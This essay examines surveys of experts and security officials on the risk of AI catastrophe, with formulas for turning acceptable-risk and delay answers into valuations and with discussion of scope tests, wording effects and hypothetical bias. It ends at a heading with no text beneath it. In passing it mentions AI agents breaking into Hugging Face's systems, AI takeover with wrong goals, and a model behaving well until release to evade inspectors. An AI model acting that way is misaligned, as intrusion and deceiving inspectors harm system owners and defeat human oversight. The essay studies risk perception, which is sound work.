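In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%. These estimates cover every cause, including nuclear war, and not only AI. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment,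 and thought the future might still be good in that case.

The same people then rated whether those working on such risks should put more or less effort into each area, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on the danger that humans will use AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. Work on making the long-term future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by an AI with the wrong goals averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less effort. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

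Respondents also chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance came near the top. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it.

These experts probably thought that AI takeover already received a large share of the available effort, and that an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere. It would be strange if they didn't much care whether AI takes over, given their median risk estimate of 25%.

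Respondents may also have interpreted the scale differently. One critic guessed that some gave plus marks to every area, as if resources could grow without limit, while others assumed a fixed total and gave a minus for every plus. An average of −0.14 could come from any mixture of the two. Critics also objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that some attendees had read memos promoting work on human takeover before they answered. An organiser conceded that the memos could have had some effect, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

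The memos broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than money. A valuation survey of this group might therefore do better to ask about years of skilled work than about dollars.

### How much risk would security officials accept?

In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work on national security. It wanted to know how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept for the benefits of AI. The institute says the survey was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and whether to go ahead regardless.

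The survey team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The institute offered $150 for completing the questionnaire, and 111 people did so between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Most did not do technical AI research. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the group a convenience sample and warn that it probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

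The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, funded the work. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that building it would be safe. The institute would welcome a finding that officials think the risk is too high. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind, helped refine the questions and supplied two of the report's four authors.

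Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About 40% put it at 5% or higher, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). In the full report, 26% put it at 10% or higher. Most put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%, so they seem to have been thinking mainly of catastrophes that humanity would survive.

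The published report does not include the questionnaire, and it describes the question about acceptable risk in two ways. In the main text, respondents gave the catastrophic risk that society should accept "in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". In the chart's caption, they gave the probability of catastrophe that would make it "unacceptable to pursue AI leadership". A respondent who answered 5% would accept a 5% risk under the first wording but reject it under the second. Neither description specifies how large the benefits would be.

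The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The institute's headline finding was that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept, but this is a share of only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. The percentages imply that about 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 34 people counted as at or above their limit are 31% of the whole sample. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 points. Some of the 9 in the same range may also have put the risk below their limit, because someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and would accept 0.9% falls below 1% on both questions. Counting only the 25 in a higher range gives 45%.

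The institute's publicity was also imprecise about which risk respondents had assessed. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili told the launch event that over half thought the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above an acceptable level. But the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including one that started with people misusing it, and 72% of respondents ranked misuse of AI among the top three threats to national security. A separate question asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, far above most respondents' estimates of catastrophe, so many of them must think people could lose control of AI without 10 million deaths.

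When the team asked directly about development speed and safety, opinions were milder:

| Preferred balance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this result as slightly skewed toward caution. In a sample of 111, the gap between 32% for safety and 29% for speed is only three or four people. The gap is clearer at the extremes, where about 13 people were strongly for safety and two were strongly for speed. In another question about priorities, only 10% wanted developers to concentrate on systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose.

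About 25 people said the risk was above their limit, but only about 13 in the whole sample strongly prioritised safety. So at least a dozen people thought society was heading for an unacceptable risk but gave a milder answer about what to do. They may have doubted that slowing down would make the country safer, or they may not have connected the two questions.

The survey closed shortly before the news that AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such news gives people a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but no obvious reason to change how much risk they would accept. If the institute repeated the survey and the limits respondents set on acceptable risk also changed, that would suggest their answers reflected a mood rather than a settled preference.

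### What a limit implies about value

A person's limit can reveal how bad they think a catastrophe would be, relative to the benefits of AI. Suppose that pursuing AI leadership brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if there is a catastrophe, and that not pursuing it brings neither. At the highest acceptable risk, *p*, the person is indifferent, so the expected loss equals the expected benefit:

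*p* × *L* = (1 − *p*) × *B*

Rearranging gives *L* ÷ *B* = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. For someone whose limit is 5%, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, so the loss is 19 times the benefit. Applied to the survey's answers, the formula gives the following ranges:

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents | Loss as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% | More than 99 |
| 1% to just under 5% | 15% (the remainder) | Between 19 and 99 |
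| 5% to just under 20% | 14% | Between 4 and 19 |
| 20% or higher | 12% | 4 or less |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% | Unknown |

The same reasoning puts a value on reducing the risk. Lowering the chance of catastrophe reduces the expected loss and also makes the benefit more likely, so each unit of probability is worth *L* + *B*, which equals *B* ÷ *p*. If the person's limit is 5%, that is 20 times the benefit. If they also value AI leadership at $1 trillion, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $200 billion to them, and cutting it by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $2 billion.

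These figures also imply a value of $1.9 million for each life, which is the $19 trillion loss divided by 10 million deaths. Someone with a limit of 1% and the same view of the benefit would value each life at $9.9 million, close to the $10 million that American policymakers use. But 10 million deaths is the survey's minimum. If the respondent pictured a billion deaths, the 5% limit implies only $19,000 a life.

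The size of the benefit is the least certain part of the calculation. Respondents had to imagine what AI leadership would bring, so two people who both gave a limit of 5% could have pictured benefits of $1 trillion and $50 trillion. The price they put on a basis point of risk would then differ fifty-fold.

The formula also assumes that giving up AI leadership would remove the risk. Many security officials would reject this, since China could still build dangerous systems. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *q* even if the United States holds back. The ratio then becomes

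*L* ÷ *B* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* − *q*)

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 4%, the person is accepting only one extra percentage point of risk, and the loss is 95 times the benefit instead of 19 times. If the person thinks holding back would make a catastrophe more likely, they should favour leadership however terrible the catastrophe would be, so their limit can't be used to estimate the loss.

Other respondents may be following a fixed rule rather than weighing losses against benefits. An official could believe, for example, that no government has the right to impose more than a 1% risk of mass death on people who have not agreed to it, whatever they stand to gain. A survey team could check by asking again with the benefits doubled. Someone who weighs losses against benefits and began with a limit of 5% should now accept about 9.5%, because 2 ÷ (2 + 19) is 0.095, while someone following a rule should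 stay at 5%.

The ranges make it impossible to calculate a mean ratio. Among the 35% who chose "below 1%", one person might have been thinking of 0.9% and another of one in a million. Their ratios would be about 110 and about a million, and a few people like the second would determine the mean. A future survey could avoid this by offering smaller risks, such as 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, though respondents may struggle to tell such small numbers apart.

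### What a delay implies about value

Delay gives a similar calculation. If a person would accept at most *D* years of delay for a cut in risk of Δ*p*, and each year without advanced AI costs them a benefit *b*, then approximately

*D* × *b* = Δ*p* × *L*

Here *L* must include the benefits of AI that a catastrophe would destroy, because the person is comparing a catastrophe with a good future with AI. Someone who would wait at most two years to cut the risk by one percentage point values the loss at 2 ÷ 0.01, or 200 years of benefits. If a year of benefits is worth $1 trillion, that person values the loss at $200 trillion.

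This works only if the survey states the cut in risk. If respondents have to guess what the delay would achieve, two people who would both accept a two-year delay can value the loss very differently. If one thinks the delay would remove ten percentage points of risk and the other thinks it would remove half a point, the first is valuing the loss at 20 years of benefits and the second at 400.

Researchers don't know which of those guesses is better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, and notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces that chance. In the model, whatever researchers learn about safety today also protects later, more powerful systems, so a delay that gives them time to learn can be very valuable. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that current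 AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a month of delay now would improve safety more than a month did then.

Under other assumptions, delay increases the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the risk that comes with each step up in capability from the risk that builds up for as long as a dangerous system exists. If all the risk is of the second kind and stays constant, going more slowly only lengthens exposure to it. The same is true if the extra time brings no progress on safety. At a risk of 1% a month, an extra year of exposure would add about 11 percentage points to a total risk that was otherwise close to zero. A researcher who believes this could reject any delay despite being very worried about catastrophe.

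The units in these models are also easy to misread. Both papers use the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Adding up the monthly rates gives a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−*H*. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a month of delay has a value of 1% if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. When the risk is small, that is almost exactly one percentage point of probability. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe, where the same reduction in hazard lowers the probability by only a quarter of a point. Reading the 1% as a full percentage point in that case would overstate the benefit of the delay by a factor of four.

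The loss from a delay is no simpler to estimate. The formula treats every year of AI's benefits as equal, but they would probably grow. A one-year delay pushes every stage of progress back by a year, so a person with 30 years to live would miss the thirtieth year of benefits. If benefits grow by 5% a year, the thirtieth year's benefit is about four times as large as the first. An analyst who valued the delay at the first year's benefit would therefore understate the loss from a catastrophe by the same factor. An elderly respondent might reject even a short delay because it could make them miss the benefits altogether.

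It also matters whether the survey asks for the longest acceptable delay or the best one. Suppose a researcher thinks the first year of delay would cut the risk by three percentage points, the second by one and the third by 0.3. If this person's ideal delay is two years, the second year is worthwhile but the third isn't, so the loss from a catastrophe is between 100 and about 333 years of benefits. An analyst who mistook the ideal for the maximum would divide two years by the total cut of four points and get 50 years, at most half the true figure.

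A survey also cannot easily replace delay with research effort. A company that moved half its capabilities researchers to safety would take less than twice as long to build a given system. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the delay is less than proportional because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. A respondent who offers half a company's research effort may therefore be offering a much shorter delay than it seems, and some of the safety gain would come from the extra safety researchers rather than the extra time.

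Respondents would also need to believe that everyone would wait. The security officials rated international coordination the least effective of the measures they considered for preventing a catastrophe. Many of them might therefore doubt that a worldwide delay could hold. They could then reject even a one-month delay, or accept a delay of years because they expect it to collapse within weeks.

Asking the same people both kinds of question would expose some of these problems. Suppose a respondent would accept at most a 5% risk and expects AI to bring 30 years of benefits, with each year equally valuable. The 5% limit implies that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as those benefits are good, equivalent to losing 600 years of them. The respondent should therefore accept a delay of about six years to cut the risk by one percentage point. If they would accept only six months, their two answers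 imply losses that differ by a factor of 12. The interviewer can then ask whether they expect the delay to fail, think the benefits would come sooner, or had never compared the two answers.

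## Testing whether answers track the size of the risk and the wording

A researcher who offers $5,000 to lower the risk of AI catastrophe by one percentage point might have offered the same sum for a tenth of a point. The $5,000 would then show that the researcher is worried, but dividing it by the size of the reduction would give a meaningless price. Economists check for this problem with a scope test, in which they ask randomly assigned groups what they would pay for different amounts of the same good and compare the answers.

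### Running the test

Suppose a survey team randomly assigns respondents to price programmes that would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1, 1 or 5 percentage points but are otherwise identical. If the groups offer to pay clearly different amounts, the size of the reduction is the likely reason. Each person should see only one programme, because people who price all three can see that the reductions differ and may raise their offers just to look consistent.

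The team should use these three reductions only for people who put the risk above 5%. The others could take a separate test with smaller reductions.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Reduction in risk | Average payment | Payment per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $2,000 | $200 |
| 1 point | $6,000 | $60 |
| 5 points | $15,000 | $30 |

The survey passes the test in the weak sense that people pay more for more safety. But the price of a basis point depends heavily on which group the analyst uses, and the highest is nearly seven times the lowest. Economists measure this responsiveness with the scope elasticity,

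ln(*W*₂ ÷ *W*₁) ÷ ln(*S*₂ ÷ *S*₁)

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are two sizes of reduction and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the payments for them. An elasticity of 1 means that payments rise in proportion, and 0 means that people ignore the size altogether. Between 0.1 and 1 point, the example gives ln 3 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.48.

A survey can also fail the test because it is too small. If individual payments have a standard deviation of $20,000, the team needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between $2,000 and $6,000. With 100 in each group, it would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

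### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The most famous case of answers failing to track size comes from research that Exxon sponsored after the Alaskan oil spill. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

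Critics of contingent valuation concluded that respondents were not valuing birds. Respondents might have pictured a single bird soaked in oil and paid to relieve their own distress, or paid for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. AI researchers could have similar motives. Someone who pays $5,000 to show that they take extinction seriously would pay the same amount whether the reduction in risk was large or small.

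Defenders of the method blamed the questionnaire, which also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three small numbers. The interviewers approached people in shopping malls and used an open question, a format that tends to produce erratic answers. The panel led by Arrow and Solow nevertheless listed inadequate response to scope among the signs of an unreliable survey.

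Later surveys have done better, but not uniformly. Carson listed more than 30 studies in 1997 in which people paid significantly more for a larger good. In 2012, Desvousges, Mathews and Train reviewed about a hundred studies and found that roughly a third passed clearly and about half gave mixed results. Surveys seem more likely to pass when respondents understand the difference between the goods and believe that the larger one can be achieved. Both conditions are hard to meet for the risk of AI catastrophe. A researcher may understand a cut of 5 points but doubt that any inspection scheme could achieve it.

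### How far should payments rise?

Payments should not always rise in strict proportion, because people run out of money. The simplified planner from the discussion of basis points can show how much this matters. Take a respondent with $200,000 who puts the risk at 10% and would pay $2,000, or 1% of their wealth, to lower it by 0.1 points. If every halving of wealth would hurt this person equally, the value of survival, *v*, satisfies

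0.901 × [*v* + ln(0.99)] = 0.9 × *v*

so *v* is about 9.1. The same person should then pay about $19,000 for a cut of one point and $76,000 for a cut of five. The increases are slightly less than tenfold and almost exactly fourfold, where strict proportion would require tenfold and fivefold. Limited wealth therefore explains little of the shortfall in the invented results, where the averages were only $6,000 and $15,000.

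Disbelief could also explain some of the weak response to the size of the risk reduction. If respondents expect a programme described as cutting risk by five points to cut it by only one, they could reasonably offer no more for it than for a one-point cut they believe in. The team can ask respondents afterwards how large a reduction they expected, and check whether the amounts they offered rise in line with that figure.

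A respondent with a fixed limit on acceptable risk could deviate in the other direction. Someone who considers any risk above 1% intolerable, and starts at 5.5%, might pay little for a one-point cut but a great deal for a five-point cut, because only the larger cut brings the risk below the limit. An elasticity above 1 would suggest that respondents have such limits. This pattern can be lost in an average, though, because other respondents may hardly react to the size of the cut.

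### Very small probabilities

People find it especially hard to distinguish between small risks. Chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 can both seem "tiny". A basis point of extinction risk, which is 1 in 10,000, is in this range. *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (Hammitt and Graham 1999) reviewed surveys about reductions in small health risks and found that the amount people said they would pay usually rose much less than in proportion to the reduction.

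The starting probability can be even less stable. Sandkühler and colleagues describe an experiment from the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in a different format. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn a 2% risk into 1 in 50 million. A respondent who believes the lower figure can't sensibly put a price on reducing the risk by one basis point, because they believe the entire risk is only 0.0002 basis points.

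Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the experiment can't show which of them lowered the estimates. A better design would use four groups, one for each combination of examples (given or not) and answer format (percentages or "1 in X"). It should also vary the examples, because they may affect what size of answer seems sensible. The chance of being killed by lightning may suggest a very small answer, while the chance of a coin landing heads seven times in a row, just under 1%, may suggest a larger one.

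If the same thing happened among AI researchers, a median answer of 5% might reflect a belief that the risk is negligible. In its defence of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts considers this unlikely. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if they had all meant minuscule numbers. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and had probably come across other rare risks, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

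These are good reasons to trust the median, but a valuation survey also depends on the lowest answers. AI Impacts accepts that many entries of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. That hardly affects the median or mean probability, but it matters much more for a price. If a researcher enters 1% but means 0.001%, an offer to remove one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would exceed the whole risk tenfold. Anyone who answers 0% or 1% should therefore get a follow-up question with smaller options.

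The "1 in X" format isn't a good remedy, because equal steps in X are not equal steps in risk. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11 lowers the risk by about 0.9 percentage points, while going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001 lowers it by about 0.0001 percentage points. Odds out of 10,000, as in the draft question about inspections, avoid this problem.

### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording on researchers themselves. Besides one of the three versions of its extinction question, each respondent in 2023 answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. It asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sandkühler and colleagues report these results:

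| What the question asked about | Number of answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 38% |

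The 100-year limit lowered the share by six points, which is in the right direction and probably not due to chance. Restricting the question to loss of control should also have lowered it, since losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Instead, the share was four points higher and the median rose from 5% to 10%. A four-point gap could be due to chance in groups of this size, but there is no sign of the expected fall. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

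This resembles a failed scope test, with probabilities instead of payments. A valuation survey could have the same problem if one group priced removing all AI risk, another priced removing only loss-of-control risk, and the second group offered more. Adding up prices for separate dangers would then greatly overstate the value of removing them all.

The five-outcome question shows an even larger effect. Its mean answer for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. But "extremely bad" includes extinction, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so the mean should have been at least as high unless they thought much of the danger came from weaker AI. Perhaps having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes lowered their answers. Both medians were 5%, so comparing only medians would have missed the difference.

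Wording also affects how soon researchers expect the benefits of AI, which matters when asking about delay. Respondents who gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible gave answers that came to 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for particular years implied 34 years. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" makes an even larger difference. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, researchers put an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people at 2042, but of full automation of all occupations at 2098. A researcher who expects most of AI's benefits in 2098 gives up much less by waiting two years than one who expects them in 2042, at least if they care mainly about people alive today.

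Some changes to a question's wording don't affect the answers. In 2023, half of the respondents who were asked how much to prioritize safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and they answered much as the others did. Designers can't tell in advance which details will matter, so they have to test them.

### Only 3% worry most about extinction

In summer 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. It included the open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports the results. The final dataset had 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited, and 3,718 of them answered this question.

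The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The researchers presented these results as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

Part of the contrast with AI Impacts comes from how the coders defined their categories. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, although AI Impacts' question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. The categories add up to 8.4%, but the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into several. Some answers about malicious use may also have referred to engineered pandemics, but according to RAI UK's article on the survey, few respondents described the misuse they had in mind.

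Asking for only one worry has a much larger effect. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than nine times the share who named misinformation in the London survey. The figures were 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe. The low figure for existential risk therefore doesn't show that few researchers are concerned about it, since few named misinformation even though most researchers are concerned about that.

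The same pattern appears within a single sample. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The shorter period explains some of this, because a researcher can expect cyberattacks this decade and still fear a loss of control later in the century.

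The results are therefore compatible, but they raise doubts about how seriously researchers take their own probabilities. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is hard to reconcile with worrying more about misinformation such as fake videos. Researchers might name misinformation because they see it every day or think they can do something about it, or they might have written 10% without thinking about what it meant.

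Asking researchers to choose between two programmes that require the same tax could help to separate these explanations. One programme would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the other would halve AI-generated misinformation for ten years. A researcher who named misinformation as their greatest worry but chose the extinction programme would show that worry is a poor guide to value. A researcher who chose the misinformation programme could explain whether they doubted the risk, discounted the future or had not compared the two harms.

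### Does the question put the idea in people's heads?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and objected that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research to assess each risk and benefit.

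Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it, complaining that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Van Erven thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent existing problems.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Grace argued that asking this need not exclude other questions, because the various concerns all add to the case for being careful. O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about their uncertainty.

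Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the five-outcome question, which asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The three versions about extinction do not require that assumption, and they produced higher estimates. The assumption therefore can't explain AI Impacts' headline figures, though mentioning extinction might.

Van Erven's objection is more serious for a valuation survey than for a forecast. A person can roughly estimate the probability that AI kills everyone without listing the ways it might happen. But to put a price on safety inspections, they need to know whether the inspections would catch the danger they have in mind. An inspector might catch a model that helps people build biological weapons but miss one that behaves well until its release. Yet describing one mechanism vividly may raise people's estimates, as the loss-of-control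 wording might have done. The team could give half the sample a specific mechanism and the other half a general description, and report the prices from both groups.

### Building checks into the questionnaire

A team can test several features of a questionnaire at once without recruiting a separate sample for each. For example, three sizes of risk reduction, two descriptions of the catastrophe and two openings make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. With 1,200 respondents, 100 people see each version, but 400 see each size of reduction and 600 see each description. The team can compare these larger groups because random assignment spreads the other features evenly between them. It would need more respondents to learn whether one feature changes the effect of another.

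One of the openings could list AI's everyday harms and its benefits before mentioning extinction. Half the respondents could see that opening, while the other half went straight to the question about the catastrophe. If that second group offered twice as much, the published price would have to be a range. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half the respondents similarly considered risks such as misinformation and inequality before a question that used extinction as an example. AI Impacts also asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, which could identify people who read "from 10% to 9%" as removing a tenth of whatever risk they believe in.

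Pictures can help people notice the size of a reduction. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked Americans how much they would pay to lower their risk of dying in a car crash, showing different groups different visual aids. People who saw an array of dots or a logarithmic scale offered more for a larger reduction, but people who saw no visual aid did not reliably do so. On a grid of 10,000 squares with 100 in each row, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is ten squares, one point is a full row and five points is five rows.

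The analyst should also compare each person's payment with their own estimate of the risk. The expected relationship depends on how the question describes the programme. If the programme removes a tenth of the risk, someone who starts at 20% gets ten times the reduction of someone who starts at 2%. With equal wealth and equal views about the harm, the formula for a small payment implies that the person at 20% should pay about 12 times as much. If the programme removes 0.1 percentage points for everybody, that person should pay only about 1.2 times as much.

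A team could randomly assign respondents to these two descriptions. If payments rose equally steeply with the starting risk under both, respondents would seem to be answering from general alarm and ignoring what the programme would do. More worried researchers may also think extinction is worse, which would raise their payments under either description but shouldn't remove the difference between the two. Individual answers can also be informative. For example, a researcher who gives a 0% risk but offers $5,000 may have rounded down a small number.

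## Testing whether respondents would act on their answers

An AI researcher who votes for a $5,000 tax in a survey doesn't have to pay it. The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. A scope test checks whether offers rise with the size of the risk reduction, so it can't detect this bias. Offers would still rise if everyone named double what they would actually pay.

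### How much people overstate

Economists measure hypothetical bias by selling something, or collecting donations, and asking similar people what they would have paid. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 28 studies that used the same type of question for stated and real payments. In 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, but a few extreme cases raised the mean to 2.60. The ratios ranged from 0.76, where real payments were higher than stated ones, to 25.08.

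Later reviews used more studies. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11 across 462 observations from 87 studies. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies. The average overstatement was almost twofold, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of only 21% for consumer goods, though it was larger for expensive products.

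Suppose an analyst applied these ratios to the invented vote on AI safety, which gave a lower bound of $12,950 for one percentage point. Dividing by the median of 1.35 gives about $9,600, and dividing by the mean of 2.60 gives about $5,000. But the ratios come from much smaller sums. The largest stated value in the data of Murphy and colleagues was $301. Their simplest formula predicts the real payment *A* from the stated payment *H*:

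ln *A* = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln *H* + 0.046 × (ln *H*)²

The formula predicts that someone who states $26.55, the average in the data, would really pay $10.24. For someone who accepts a $50,000 tax, it predicts a real payment of about $58,000, more than the person agreed to. That is absurd, so the formula can't correct answers about sums this large.

Economists also disagree about how to interpret the comparisons. Hu told Crane that the true gap might be larger, because even the "real" payments came from experiments whose participants sometimes knew they were being watched. Johnston and colleagues have the opposite concern, because few of the studies gave people a reason to answer the hypothetical question truthfully, and comparisons with actual public votes suggest that overstatement isn't universal. A carefully designed vote might therefore need less correction than the averages imply.

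Surveys may overstate mainly how many people would give, rather than how much each would give. In an experiment on protecting two Montana rivers, more people said they would donate than donated when asked for cash, but those who gave real money gave about as much as the others had promised. If AI researchers behave similarly, the share voting yes is likely to be too high.

### Reminders, certainty ratings and real consequences

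The easiest remedy is a reminder, which economists call cheap talk. The questionnaire explains that people often promise more than they would pay and asks respondents not to do so. Crane reports that this closed 41% of the gap between stated and actual payments in Penn and Hu's analysis. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a review of 67 studies, found that the reminder lowered stated values by about 20% on average. The two results are consistent. If people say $200 and would pay $100, closing 41% of the gap lowers the answer to $159, a fall of about 20%.

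Johnston and colleagues are wary of such reminders, partly because reminding respondents of the cost draws their attention to it above everything else. Telling respondents that the payment is imaginary may also lead them to think their answers don't matter.

After voting, respondents rate how sure they are that they would really pay, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and the analyst changes the less certain yes votes to no. This closed 99% of the gap between stated and actual values in Penn and Hu's analysis. Loomis (2014) also concludes that it can bring stated values down to what people actually give. But the result depends on the certainty cut-off. In *Eliciting willingness to pay without bias* (2009), only yes votes rated close to 10 matched real purchases. A later review by Penn and Hu (2023), *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that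 the method can overcorrect.

Suppose 60 of 100 AI researchers accept a $5,000 tax, and 20 of them rate their certainty that they would pay at 10 and another 15 at 9. Counting only the tens gives 20% support, while including the nines gives 35%. Johnston and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical basis for choosing a cutoff. AI researchers could also give low ratings because they doubt that inspections would work, even if they are sure they would pay for inspections that did. The survey should ask separately how sure they are that they would pay and how sure they are that inspections would work.

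Another remedy is to give the answers consequences. Zawojska (2019) distinguishes policy consequentiality, the belief that answers may influence a decision, from payment consequentiality, the belief that respondents will have to pay if the policy goes ahead. In Penn and Hu's analysis, emphasising that honest answers matter closed 95% of the gap. Johnston and colleagues consider the most promising approach to be a consequential survey with a binding payment. They also recommend telling respondents who funded the survey and how the team will share the results.

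In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 with a remedy and 1.58 without one. General improvements in surveys may explain some of that difference, since average bias fell over the years as the remedies spread.

### The 1993 rules and what changed

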